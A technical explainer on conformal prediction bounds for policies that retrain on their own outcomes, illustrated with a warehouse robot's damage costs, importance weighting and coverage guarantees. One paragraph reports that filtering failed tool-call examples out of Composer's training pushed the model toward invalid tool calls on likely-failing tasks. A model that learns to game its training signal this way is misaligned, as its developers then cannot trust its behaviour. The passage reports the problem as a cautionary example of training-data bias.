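# Conformal coverage for policies that keep learning after deployment

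## What conformal coverage promises, and how a learning policy breaks it

Conformal prediction uses past outcomes to build a set of plausible values for the next one, with a stated probability that the set will contain it. It works with any predictive model, good or bad, and makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the most common version, split conformal prediction, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The method's one real condition is exchangeability, which means that the past outcomes and the next one have the same joint distribution in whatever order they are listed.

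A policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, rarely meets that condition if it keeps learning after deployment. It retrains on the outcomes of its own actions, so every update changes the process that generates the next outcome.

Several fields already run such loops. A recommender system picks what to show and then trains on the clicks. Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* that only the chosen action's outcome enters the calibration data. In robotics, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes one shared policy that improved using the pooled experience of 96 robots. Protein engineers fit a model to measured sequences and then use it to propose the next sequence to measure. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) address this case in *Conformal Prediction for the Design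 Problem*.

The code editor Cursor, for example, trains language models on user feedback. Its Tab model, which suggests the programmer's next edit, handled over 400 million requests a day according to Jain (2025), *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The developers train it by reinforcement learning on which suggestions users accept or reject, and at the time they needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and collect the data for the next. Jain says the basic difficulty in training is that after an update, the only samples left come from the previous policy. The same difficulty applies to calibration. Cursor has since used this approach for its larger coding model, Composer, with new versions as often as every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*).

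The team training Composer at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Those examples never earned a negative reward, so training pushed the model towards invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. A calibration set drawn from the same filtered log would have lacked the failures it was supposed to count.

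### A bound for a warehouse robot

Suppose a robot carries goods through a warehouse. Each episode is one job, from picking up a load to setting it down, and its cost is the damage in dollars, observed at the end. Every night a script retrains the policy on the robot's logs. The reward is mostly for loads moved per hour, so an update can raise the damage as well as lower it. The owner wants an upper bound on the damage in the next episode that holds with probability at least 90%, so the tolerated miscoverage rate, alpha, is 0.1.

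Suppose for now that nobody retrains anything. Split conformal prediction then gives the figure in four steps.

1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly an outcome fits the prediction, with larger meaning worse. Here the cost itself will do.
2. Run the policy for n episodes and record their scores. These episodes are the calibration set. Take n = 99.
3. Compute the rank k = ⌈(1 − alpha)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With these numbers k = 0.9 × 100 = 90.
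4. Sort the 99 costs and take the 90th smallest as the bound. The prediction set is every cost from zero up to it.

The n + 1 in the third step accounts for the episode that has not happened yet. It also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. With 8 episodes the rank would be 9, but there are only 8 costs, so the only valid bound is infinity. With 9 episodes the bound is the largest cost seen.

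Using the raw cost as the score gives the same dollar bound for a crate of towels and a crate of wine glasses. An engineer could instead train a model to predict the damage for each kind of load and use the observed cost divided by that prediction as the score, which would give a low bound for towels and a high one for glass. Coverage holds with either score, but a poor score makes the sets too wide to be useful, which is why Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score "the single most important decision" in practice.

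The one thing the engineer may not do is fit that damage model on the 99 calibration episodes. A model tends to overfit the data it trained on, so its errors there look smaller than its errors on a new load, and the 90th smallest of them comes out too low. Hence the "split" in the name: earlier episodes for fitting the score, separate ones for calibrating it. (Full conformal prediction avoids the split by refitting the model once for every candidate value of the next outcome, which costs far more computation.)

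### Why the 90th smallest of 99 is enough

We assume that the 100 costs, the 99 in the calibration set and the one still to come, are exchangeable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but the argument doesn't require independence. If the robot handles 100 crates from a single truckload in random order, the costs are exchangeable even though they depend on each other, since a fragile crate that has already gone by cannot come again.

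Suppose someone writes the 100 costs on cards without marking which card belongs to the next episode. Under exchangeability, each card is equally likely to be that one, so the rank of the next cost among all 100, counting from the smallest, is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that the test point has no special status among the calibration data.

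The next cost stays within the bound exactly when at most 89 of the 99 old costs lie below it, that is, when its rank among all 100 costs is 90 or less. This has probability 90/100. If episodes can have equal costs, as they often would since a real robot would break nothing on most trips, the probability is at least 90%.

This guarantee does not depend on the distribution of the costs or on how good the policy is. The 90% is an average over the draw of both the 99 calibration episodes and the next episode, which this reference calls per-episode coverage. It is not guaranteed for each kind of load or for each particular set of 99 calibration episodes.

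### One update, in numbers

If the costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 dollars, small damage is common and large damage is increasingly rare. The true 90% point is 10 × ln 10, or about 23 dollars, and the 90th smallest of 99 costs is usually within a few dollars of that.

Overnight the policy changes and the mean cost rises to 14. Nobody touches the bound. The probability that the next cost exceeds 23 is now exp(−23/14), or about 19%, nearly double what the owner accepted. In general, when the mean moves from 10 to m, the old bound fails with probability 0.1 raised to the power 10/m:

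| Mean cost after the update | Episodes above the old bound of 23 | Bound needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4% | 16 |
| 10 | 10% | 23 |
| 12 | 15% | 28 |
| 14 | 19% | 32 |
| 20 | 32% | 46 |

The change can be gradual. If the mean rises 2% a night, it goes from 10 to 14 in 17 nights. No single night's increase would stand out, because the average of 99 such costs already varies by about 10% by chance.

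Learning can also leave a bound too high. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that training with 96 robots raised success at packaging phones from 79.2% to 98.3%. A damage bound calibrated before that improvement would probably have been much too high afterwards, which is safe but wasteful. The dangerous case is when training rewards something other than the cost being bounded, such as speed when the bound is on damage.

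*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a general limit on the loss of coverage. The loss is at most a weighted sum of distances, one for each calibration episode, with a weight of 1/100 each in the plain method. Each distance measures how far the joint distribution of the whole list of scores moves when that episode's score is swapped with the score of the upcoming episode. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. In the jump from 10 to 14, each distance is 1/6, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 16.5 percentage points, while the actual loss is about 9. The limit is correct but hard to use in advance, because computing the distances requires knowledge of the new policy's costs, which the owner doesn't have.

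So far, the example has treated the update as only a change in the mean cost. Learning can break coverage in three separate ways, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### A different policy produces the next episode

Suppose the robot has a gentle grip with a mean cost of 8 dollars and a fast grip with a mean cost of 18, both exponentially distributed. The old policy uses the fast grip in 20% of episodes, so the overall mean is 10 dollars and the 90% point is again about 23. An update raises the share of fast grips to 60%. The mean rises to 14 dollars, and about 19% of episodes now exceed the old bound, up from 10%, even though the cost distribution of each grip is unchanged.

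The usual correction is weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. An engineer who knows both policies can compute an importance weight for each logged episode by dividing the probability of its action under the new policy by the probability under the old one. A fast grip gets 0.6/0.2 = 3 and a gentle grip gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. With enough episodes, the 90% point of the reweighted costs is about 33 dollars, which is correct for the new policy before that policy has run.

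The guarantee rests on two assumptions. The new policy must not depend on the calibration costs, and each grip must cost the same as it did before. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) state explicitly in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that the standard method treats the shift as fixed in advance, independent of the calibration data. A policy from a vendor who has never seen the warehouse's logs meets this first assumption, but a policy retrained on those logs every night does not.

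### The calibration data helped to choose the policy

Suppose the engineer trains twenty candidate policies, runs each for 99 episodes, computes a bound for each, and deploys the one with the lowest bound. Suppose also that training changed nothing, so all twenty behave exactly like the old policy, with a mean cost of 10. A bound picked in advance covers the next episode with probability 90%, but the lowest of the twenty fails about 16% of the time. The policy's behavior hasn't changed, so importance weights have nothing to correct. The lowest bound is low because its 99 episodes happened to go well, which doesn't make the next episode any more likely to go well. A new bound computed from another 99 episodes, run after the choice, would be valid.

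*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem when someone estimates the risk of every candidate and deploys the most aggressive one that looks safe. This selection favours candidates whose risk has been underestimated. The paper notes that earlier conformal methods can give valid sets for the actions of a fixed policy, but the guarantee no longer holds if those sets are used to select the policy.

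Retraining does this even without an explicit comparison between candidates. If the fast grip had a lucky week, the update makes fast grips more probable. The reweighting then gives those lucky episodes a weight above 1, and the bound comes out too low. If the fast grip had an unlucky week, the update makes it rarer and its bad episodes get small weights, which also pushes the bound down.

The card argument shows where the proof fails. The ordinary weighted version lets us swap the next episode with a logged one if we adjust for the probabilities of the two actions. But if the next episode had been in the log, the script would have trained on different data and produced a different policy, which would have changed the probabilities in the weights. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift. The distribution of inputs or actions depends on earlier data, while the outcome for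 a given input and action behaves as before. For example, a protein's fluorescence doesn't depend on how the engineer came to propose it. In their setting, the data determine the next distribution only once, whereas the robot's log after a month holds episodes from about thirty policies, each of which depends on everything before it.

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts from weights that count every order in which the episodes could have occurred. It proves that these weights reduce to the ordinary per-episode ratios when a single fixed policy collected all the data and the target policy is also fixed. Outside that case, the per-episode ratios do not explicitly account for the dependence between rounds. Exact weights over all orders exist in principle, but 100 episodes have about 10 to the power 158 orders, so in practice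 the weights must be approximated.

### The warehouse reacts to the robot

Both the ordinary weights and the feedback versions assume that the same action in the same situation keeps producing the same distribution of costs. *Conformal Policy Control* relies on this when it treats the change in the policy's action probabilities as the only difference between past and future, and a footnote requires the environment to be stationary.

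Performative shift is a change in the environment's behavior caused by deploying the policy. Suppose the robot's first weeks go well and the packers, seeing few breakages, start to use less padding. Every grip now costs 40% more than before, but the share of fast grips stays at 20%. Every importance weight then equals 1, so the reweighted bound stays at 23 dollars, and about 18% of episodes exceed it.

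The problem is more immediate for robots that move among people or other machines, which can react within the episode itself. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) finds that every policy update violates exchangeability for this reason. It describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which the planner needs a safety margin to produce a policy, but only data from that policy can calibrate the margin. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that when a controller uses the uncertainty bounds, updating the bounds can by itself change later trajectories and errors. If the warehouse ties the robot's speed limit to the damage bound, a new bound changes the next episode even if the retraining script didn't run that night.

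The missing padding does not appear in any record of action probabilities, only in the costs of later episodes. Methods that move the threshold after each outcome, such as adaptive conformal inference, can respond to it, but only after some of those costs have exceeded the bound.

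## Choosing which guarantee to ask for

The robot's owner wants a damage bound that holds with probability at least 90%. This requirement can be made precise in several ways, and a bound can satisfy one and fail another. The table lists the versions that matter for a learning policy, with alpha = 0.1, and what each one means for the robot's next 1,000 episodes.

Y_t is the cost of episode t, C_t is its prediction set, and D is the calibration set. Y_t(a) is the cost that action a would have caused in episode t, whether or not the robot chose it, and C_t(a) is the prediction set for that action. A miss is an episode whose cost falls outside its prediction set. We assume that no load is worth more than 100 dollars and define the loss L as the damage divided by 100.

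| Guarantee | Formula | Reading for 1,000 episodes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode coverage | P(Y_t in C_t) ≥ 1 − alpha for each t | Each episode has at most a 10% chance of a miss, so at most 100 misses on average | An unlucky calibration set makes the bound too low for all 1,000 |
| Per-episode coverage with high probability over the calibration draw | P( P(Y_t in C_t, given D) ≥ 1 − alpha ) ≥ 1 − delta | With delta = 0.05, at least 95 calibration sets in 100 give a bound that at most 10% of episodes exceed | The other five sets; a higher bound for everyone |
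| Long-run coverage | Share of episodes 1 to T with Y_t in C_t tends to 1 − alpha | About 100 misses, within a margin that shrinks as T grows | All the misses can come together, and the sets can be useless |
| Counterfactual coverage | For each action a, share of episodes with Y_t(a) in C_t(a) is close to 1 − alpha | With the fast grip on all 1,000 jobs, the fast-grip bounds would have held in about 900; likewise for the gentle grip | The log shows one grip per episode, so nobody can count these misses directly |
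| Bound on risk | E[L] ≤ alpha, with L between 0 and 1 | Average damage of at most 10 dollars, or 10,000 in total | 100 total losses and 900 clean trips satisfy it |

### One calibration set, many episodes

The 90% in the first row is an average over calibration sets, but the owner collects only one set and may use its bound for months.

The true coverage of a split conformal bound varies from one calibration set to the next, and *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives its distribution, a Beta distribution. For the 90th smallest of 99 costs, the mean is 90% and the standard deviation is 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give a bound with true coverage below 90%, and about 6% give one below 85%. Over 1,000 episodes under one frozen bound, the number of misses averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 31. (Recomputing the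 bound after every episode from all the costs so far brings that down to about 9.5 if the costs stay exchangeable, because misses in different episodes are then independent, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call a surprising result.)

*PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) targets the guarantee in the second row, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". For a fixed policy, its rule takes a binomial count of 99 trials with probability 0.1 each and finds the largest k for which the probability of a count of k or less is at most delta. With delta = 0.05, k is 4, so the bound is the 95th smallest cost instead of the 90th. In the exponential example, this raises the bound from about 23 dollars to about 31. The rule also needs at least 29 calibration episodes to give a finite bound, while the plain version needed 9.

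Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how long the bound stays in use. An owner who collects a new calibration set every few days averages over calibration sets anyway, so the plain version is probably enough. If one set has to serve for 1,000 episodes, the guarantee in the second row is the better choice.

### Long-run coverage can be worthless

Long-run coverage seems well suited to a policy that keeps learning, because it needs no assumption about the data. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proves this guarantee for a method that adjusts its threshold after each outcome. However the policy changes, the miss rate after T episodes differs from the target rate alpha by at most (0.9 + g)/(gT), where g is the step size and the method starts at alpha = 0.1.

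With the paper's own step size of g = 0.005, the margin after 1,000 episodes is 18 percentage points, so the theorem allows anywhere from 0 to 281 misses. A step size of 0.05 narrows that range to 81–119 misses but makes the bound fluctuate more.

The larger problem is that the guarantee is so easy to satisfy. A rule that declares every cost plausible in nine episodes out of ten, and no cost plausible in the tenth, misses exactly 100 times in 1,000 episodes, whatever the robot does, and tells the owner nothing. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes this rule among its baselines as the "Trivial Predictor". Real methods can come to behave in a similar way. Qiao and colleagues point out that the proof for the threshold method still holds when the method outputs everything or nothing in a lasting share of episodes.

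A long-run coverage guarantee also doesn't restrict when the misses happen. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a rule that gives the widest set for the first 90% of the time and the smallest set for the rest, so that all misses fall in one block at the end. Something similar could happen in the warehouse by accident. Suppose the robot does 100 jobs a week, and the bound is loose enough that no job exceeds it in nine weeks out of ten. In week seven, a bad update makes the policy rough, and every job exceeds the bound. Coverage over the ten weeks is still exactly 90%, even though the person on shift in week seven saw 100 misses in a row.

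A better measure for this purpose is the distance between 90% and the actual probability of coverage at each step, given the past, averaged over all steps. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) uses this measure. For the everything-or-nothing rule, the distance is 10 points in nine episodes and 90 points in the tenth, or 18 on average. For the 90th smallest of 99 stable costs, the average is about 2.4. Nobody knows these probabilities outside a simulation, but an owner can ask for coverage over short windows, as Gibbs and Candès did for stock prices with windows of 500 trading days.

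If the guarantee must hold on arbitrary sequences, an owner who also demands short sets has to accept more misses. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) compares a method's average set length with that of the best fixed interval chosen in hindsight. Any method that stays within a constant factor of that length must, on some sequences, have a miss rate that is a multiple of alpha, and this multiple grows with the range of scales the outcomes might have.

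It is also unwise to demand too exact a long-run rate. Even a perfect bound on stable costs gives a miss count that varies by about 9.5 either way over 1,000 episodes. A contract that requires 100 misses, plus or minus 2, would force the method to set some bounds wrongly to make up for luck. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) finds that if the permitted deviation in the miss rate shrinks no faster than one over the square root of T, a method can meet it on every sequence and still match the error rate of split conformal prediction on stable data. A tighter requirement reduces accuracy in individual episodes.

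### Actions the robot rarely takes, and the size of a miss

The first three rows concern what the robot did, but an owner deciding whether to allow more fast grips needs to know about an action the policy seldom chooses. In one of Qiao and colleagues' tests, the policy's probability for an action could fall as low as 0.001, and a nominal 90% set covered only about 42% of the outcomes the worst-covered action would have had. Their remedy gives more weight to observed misses on rare actions.

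Counterfactual coverage is also useful when the policy shifts. Separate 90% bounds for the two grips are about 18 dollars for the gentle one and 41 dollars for the fast one. Both stay correct when an update makes fast grips more common, the change that made the single 23-dollar bound fail. But each bound holds only on average over all loads, so the fast-grip bound can fail if the updated policy uses the fast grip only for crates of glass.

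All four kinds of coverage ignore the size of a miss, so against a bound of 23 dollars, costs of 24 and 100 dollars each count as one miss. A bound on risk limits the average loss but allows rare disasters, which suits an owner who pays for breakages out of one yearly budget. Coverage is better for an owner for whom exceeding the bound is itself the problem, say because the insurance stops there. Coverage is a special case of a bound on risk, with a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Risk bounds also come in the same two strengths as per-episode coverage. Guo and colleagues contrast keeping the expected risk below alpha with keeping the chance that the risk exceeds alpha below delta.

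### Why per-episode coverage needs an assumption

Per-episode coverage is what most people have in mind when they ask for a bound. Unfortunately, no method can provide it in a useful form for a policy about which nothing is known. Srinivas notes that on fully arbitrary data a predictor "essentially has to output the whole space". The argument is short:

1. Suppose some rule turns the robot's log into a set C, and the next cost lies in C with probability at least 90%, whatever tonight's update does.
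2. Pick any cost y between 0 and 100 dollars, say 63. Imagine that the update produces a policy that causes exactly y dollars of damage every time. The log predates the update, so C has the same distribution as it would have had otherwise.
3. The next cost is now certain to be y. It lies in C exactly when y does, so y must lie in C with probability at least 90%.
4. This holds for every y. The expected length of C is the integral of these probabilities from 0 to 100, so it is at least 0.9 × 100 = 90.

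The result is even worse for a damage bound. The set runs from zero to the bound and must contain 100 with probability at least 90%, so at least 90% of the time the bound is the full 100 dollars, which the owner already knew.

One way to reach this limit is to ignore the log and declare everything plausible with probability 90% and nothing plausible otherwise. This is the everything-or-nothing rule with a random draw in place of the fixed cycle.

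No real update makes a robot break exactly 63 dollars' worth of goods on every trip, but ruling that case out means assuming a limit on how far an update can move the outcomes. The useful question is how much such an assumption improves the guarantee.

### How much coverage an update can cost

Total variation distance is convenient here because it bounds how much the probability of any event, including a miss, can differ between two distributions. If the next episode's distribution is within distance d of the one that produced the calibration set, coverage is at least 1 − alpha − d. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) states this bound for a calibration set drawn from a single distribution, as a step toward results about systems that retrain until they settle.

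When the mean cost rises from 10 to 14 dollars, d is about 0.12, so coverage can't fall below 78%. The more general theorem in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* only guarantees 73.5% in that case, but it also applies to calibration sets that mix episodes from several policies. When episodes are independent, one at distance d can count for as much as 2d − d², or 0.36 when d is 0.2.

In the worst case, the distances between successive distributions add up. If each update moves the distribution by 0.02, ten updates can move it by 0.2 and reduce a bound's coverage from 90% to 70%. This can happen if each update pushes another 2% of episodes from harmless to above the bound. After 45 such updates, the guaranteed coverage is zero.

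The inequality is especially useful for a learning policy because the comparison works separately for each calibration set that could have occurred. It therefore holds even if the retraining script saw the calibration episodes or the packers reacted to the robot, provided that every update that could have resulted stays within d. It does not protect against choosing among the bounds. The engineer who took the lowest of twenty bounds lost 6 points of coverage at distance zero. Nor does it help if the engineer fitted the score on the calibration episodes, which is why Mahrous and Di Pietro draw their calibration episodes only after fixing the predictor.

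An owner who knows d can allow for it in advance by calibrating to a stricter level. With 99 episodes and updates of 0.02 each, the bound must be the 92nd smallest cost for the guarantee to hold after one update, the 94th after two, the 96th after three and the 98th after four. In the exponential example, these bounds are about 26, 29, 33 and 42 dollars, up from 23. For the guarantee to hold after a fifth update, the bound would have to be infinite, because five updates of 0.02 add up to the entire 10% allowed miss rate.

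No other way of using the same old data would avoid this. Suppose that after ten updates the robot behaves as before in 80% of episodes and causes some fixed cost y in the other 20%. Even if the set always contains the cost when the robot behaves as before, it must contain y at least half the time to reach 90% coverage overall. Since y could be anywhere in the 100-dollar range, the set's expected length must be at least 50 dollars.

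The coverage loss is additive, so it matters most when alpha is small. If the tolerated miss rate is 1%, a single update with a total variation distance of 0.02 can raise it to 3%. Total variation can also exaggerate the danger. If costs used to be in whole cents and the accounts department starts adding half a cent to each, the distance jumps to 1 and the bound becomes useless, although coverage barely changes. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) therefore bounds the loss by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of falling below the same threshold. That distance is about 0.001 in the half-cent case. For the two exponential distributions, the two distances are equal, so the new bound is no tighter.

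### The question to settle first

Before choosing a row of the table, the owner should consider what is known about how far one update can change the outcomes. A trial run gives only weak evidence of this. If an update wrecks 2% of loads, there is still about a 14% chance that 99 trial episodes will include no wrecks.

A limit built into the retraining script is better evidence. If the distribution of costs for each grip and the mix of loads stay the same, the outcomes can't shift more than the action probabilities do. So if the script can change the probability of a fast grip by at most 2 percentage points a night for every kind of load, d is at most 0.02. The cap doesn't limit the shift in outcomes if the packers start to use less padding.

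If the owner has a limit like this, and the total movement since the last calibration stays well below alpha, the owner can reasonably ask for per-episode coverage. Without such a limit, a seller who offers per-episode coverage for a policy that has not yet run is relying on an assumption and should be able to name it. In that case, the owner can hold the new version fixed and calibrate it on episodes it has run, or accept long-run coverage and insist on seeing the coverage for each week.

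## Reweighting episodes collected under earlier policies

A new policy version has no bound until it has run 99 episodes of its own. The robot's owner may already have thousands of episodes from earlier versions, and an engineer can reweight them to stand in for the new version's if the log shows how likely each version was to choose each action. The engineer can then calculate how far the update moved the action probabilities instead of assuming it. The method still assumes that each action has the same consequences as before.

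### When one fixed policy collected the log

The update raised the share of fast grips from 20% to 60%, so each logged fast grip got a weight of 3 (60/20) and each gentle one got 0.5 (40/80). Suppose the log holds 80 gentle and 20 fast episodes, and the new policy has just chosen a fast grip. The engineer computes the bound as follows.

1. Add up the logged weights: 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 = 100.
2. Add the next episode's own weight, 3, and place it at a cost of infinity, because nobody has seen that cost yet. The total is 103.
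3. Go through the logged costs from the smallest up, adding their weights, until the sum reaches 90% of the total, or 92.7. The cost at that point is the bound.

The logged episodes above the bound can then have a total weight of at most 7.3, which allows, for example, two fast episodes and two gentle ones. With equal weights, nine of the 100 episodes could lie above the bound.

This version can only be used after the policy has picked its grip. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) gives a version that works beforehand by weighting the outcome instead of the action. (A contextual bandit is a problem in which each episode is a single decision.) The weight of a cost is its probability density under the new policy divided by its density under the old one, in the same situation. In the warehouse, a logged cost near zero gets a weight of 0.75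 and a cost of 60 dollars gets about 2.7, because a cost that high probably came from a fast grip.

With exact weights, the resulting set has the usual per-episode coverage. But the weights depend on how costs are distributed for each action, which the engineer has to estimate from a separate part of the log. Taufiq and colleagues prove that the coverage lost is at most half the average absolute error in the weights. The true weights average 1, and an average error of 0.1 could reduce 90% coverage to 85%.

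Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, avoid the cost model by discarding part of the log. For each logged episode, they draw an action from an auxiliary policy and keep the episode if the two actions match. The auxiliary policy's probabilities are proportional to the importance weights, which in the warehouse gives 6/7 for fast grips and 1/7 for gentle ones. Fast grips then make up 60% of the kept episodes, the same share as under the new policy. Drawing from the new policy itself would keep 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the log as fast grips and 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% as gentle ones, so fast grips would make up only 27% of the sample. If episodes from some situations are kept more often than others, a further weight, which depends only on action probabilities, corrects for that.

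This method has a finite-sample coverage guarantee when the engineer knows the logging policy, but if the engineer has to estimate that policy, the guarantee holds only as the log size goes to infinity. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, weighting by outcome fell below the target coverage when the cost model was wrong, and naive matching did so when the new policy was random.

Wan and colleagues also discard episodes, keeping each one with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. The engineer would keep every fast grip and one in six gentle grips, a third of the log. The remaining episodes are a true sample from the new policy, so Wan and colleagues' rule for coverage with high probability over the calibration draw applies directly. For a robot whose control software records its own action probabilities, discarding looks safer because a wrong cost model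 can't weaken the guarantee. Weighting by outcome makes more sense when the log is too short to discard two thirds of it.

### Why a learning policy's log is different

These methods assume that one policy collected the whole log, which isn't true of a robot that retrains every night.

The problem also arises in Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model's predictions to choose the next experiment. Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, build conformal sets into that choice. They acknowledge that the coverage guarantee they rely on doesn't apply once experiments are chosen this way. They add that it may not apply in the first round either, because even a large existing dataset may not consist of independent draws.

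### One retraining step

Fannjiang and colleagues define feedback covariate shift for a single round, in which independent episodes from one policy determine the next policy. The rule for choosing the next policy can be any that ignores the order of the episodes.

The next episode keeps its ordinary weight. For a logged episode, the engineer replaces that episode in the log with the next one, assigns the next one a candidate cost, and retrains the policy. The numerator of the ratio becomes the probability that this retrained policy would choose the replaced episode's action.

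Suppose the retraining script raises the share of fast grips from 20% to 60% if their average logged cost is below 18 dollars, and otherwise leaves it at 20%. The average was just under 18, partly because one fast grip broke nothing and cost zero, so the script raised the share. Ordinary reweighting gives that episode a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. If the next episode is also a fast grip but costs 60 dollars, swapping it into the log in place of the zero-cost episode raises the average above 18. The script then leaves the share at 20%, and the zero-cost episode's weight is 0.2/0.2 = 1. If the next episode instead costs zero, the swap doesn't change the average and the weight stays at 3.

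The weights therefore differ for each candidate cost, and the engineer has to test candidates one by one. With 99 episodes and 100 candidates, this could take 10,000 retrainings. Fannjiang and colleagues show that 100 retrainings are enough for some models, such as linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

Data splitting avoids the retraining. If the script trains only on one part of the log and the engineer calibrates on the other, the new policy is fixed with respect to the calibration episodes, and the ordinary weights are exact again. However, the policy learns from fewer episodes.

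### Several policies, counted by hand

The multi-round version by Prinster and colleagues starts from the unordered collection of episodes, as the proof for exchangeable data does. Each episode's weight is the probability that it came last, which is the total probability of the orders that end with that episode divided by the total probability of all possible orders.

Suppose three successive policies choose action a with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and otherwise choose b. Each runs for one episode, and the three episodes contain one a and two b's. For now, the policies are fixed in advance.

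| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| a, b, b | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| b, a, b | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| b, b, a | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

The two b episodes have different costs, so each row stands for two orders. The probabilities of the six orders add up to 0.84, and the orders in which the a came last account for 0.04 of that. The chance that the last draw was the a is therefore 0.04/0.84, or about 5%, and each b has a chance of about 48% of being last. These chances are the weights on the three costs.

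Every order contains the same three pairs of action and cost, so the probabilities of the costs multiply each row by the same number and cancel. This holds only if the environment hasn't changed.

The ordinary ratios give a different answer. If the episodes arrived in the order a, b, b, their ratios are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 1, which puts about 9% of the weight on a. So with more than one logging policy, the ordinary weights are inexact even when no policy has been trained on the data.

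The policy now learns from the cost of each episode, starting with a probability of 0.8 for a. An episode is expensive if it costs more than 20 dollars and cheap otherwise. The probability of a drops by 0.3 after an expensive a or a cheap b, and rises by 0.1 after a cheap a or an expensive b. The a episode cost 30 dollars, and the two b episodes cost 5 and 25.

| Order | Probability of a at each step | Probability of the order |
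|---|---|---|
| a (30), b (5), b (25) | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.320 |
| a (30), b (25), b (5) | 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.160 |
| b (5), a (30), b (25) | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.080 |
| b (25), a (30), b (5) | 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.072 |
| b (5), b (25), a (30) | 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.060 |
| b (25), b (5), a (30) | 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.012 |

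The orders in which a came last make up 0.072 of the 0.704 total, or about 10% instead of 5%. The two b episodes no longer have equal weights either, since the 25-dollar one has 57% and the 5-dollar one has 33%. If the real order was the first row, the policies that ran were the same as before, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so the difference comes entirely from the policies that would have run if the episodes had arrived in another order.

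Prinster and colleagues prove that a conformal set weighted by these probabilities has per-episode coverage for any joint distribution with a known density. For a learning policy, they need only the part of that density that describes how the policy chooses inputs or actions.

Reweighting is difficult because the episodes can be ordered in so many ways. If the first n episodes come from one fixed policy and the next t come from a policy that changes each time, the number of terms to compute is (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + t), provided each update ignores the order of its training data. With n = 99, one update requires 100 terms, two require 10,100 and five require about 11 billion. If the policy changes from the first episode, the number of terms is the factorial of the total number of episodes.

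Data splitting helps here too. Prinster and colleagues use it in some of their experiments, assigning each new point to training or calibration by a coin flip. Given the training episodes, the sequence of policies is then fixed, and the calibration episodes are independent draws from known policies. The correct weights are therefore those in the first table, and computing them doesn't require retraining on the episodes in other orders. This works only if the calibration episodes never influence a policy, even indirectly, such as through a decision about when to stop training.

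### Cheaper weights and what they guarantee

Even with fixed policies, the sum over orders is impractical when every episode has its own situation. Three approximations are available.

Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights by keeping only the factors for the last d steps. With n = 99 and 50 updates, d = 1 requires 149 terms and d = 3 about 3.2 million. A larger d brings the weights closer to the exact ones but takes more computation, and the full guarantee holds only when d covers every step that matters.

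*Conformal Policy Control* treats all past policies as one mixture. In the example, the first two policies give a an average probability of 0.65, so the a gets a weight of 0.2/0.65 and each b gets 0.8/0.35. With one past policy, this is the ordinary weighting. Guo and colleagues point out that with several, the coverage-style guarantee in *Conformal Policy Control* holds only for exact permutation weights, and nobody had worked out how the mixture weights relate to them.

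Guo and colleagues propose Sinkhorn scaling instead. Their table has one row per policy and one column per episode, and each entry is the probability that the policy gives to that episode's action. Here the rows are (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.8). The algorithm rescales each row to sum to 1, then each column, and repeats until all rows and columns sum to 1. The last row then contains the approximate weights. With 100 episodes the table has 10,000 entries, which a computer can handle easily. The approximation replaces the intractable entropy of the distribution over whole orders with a sum over single entries.

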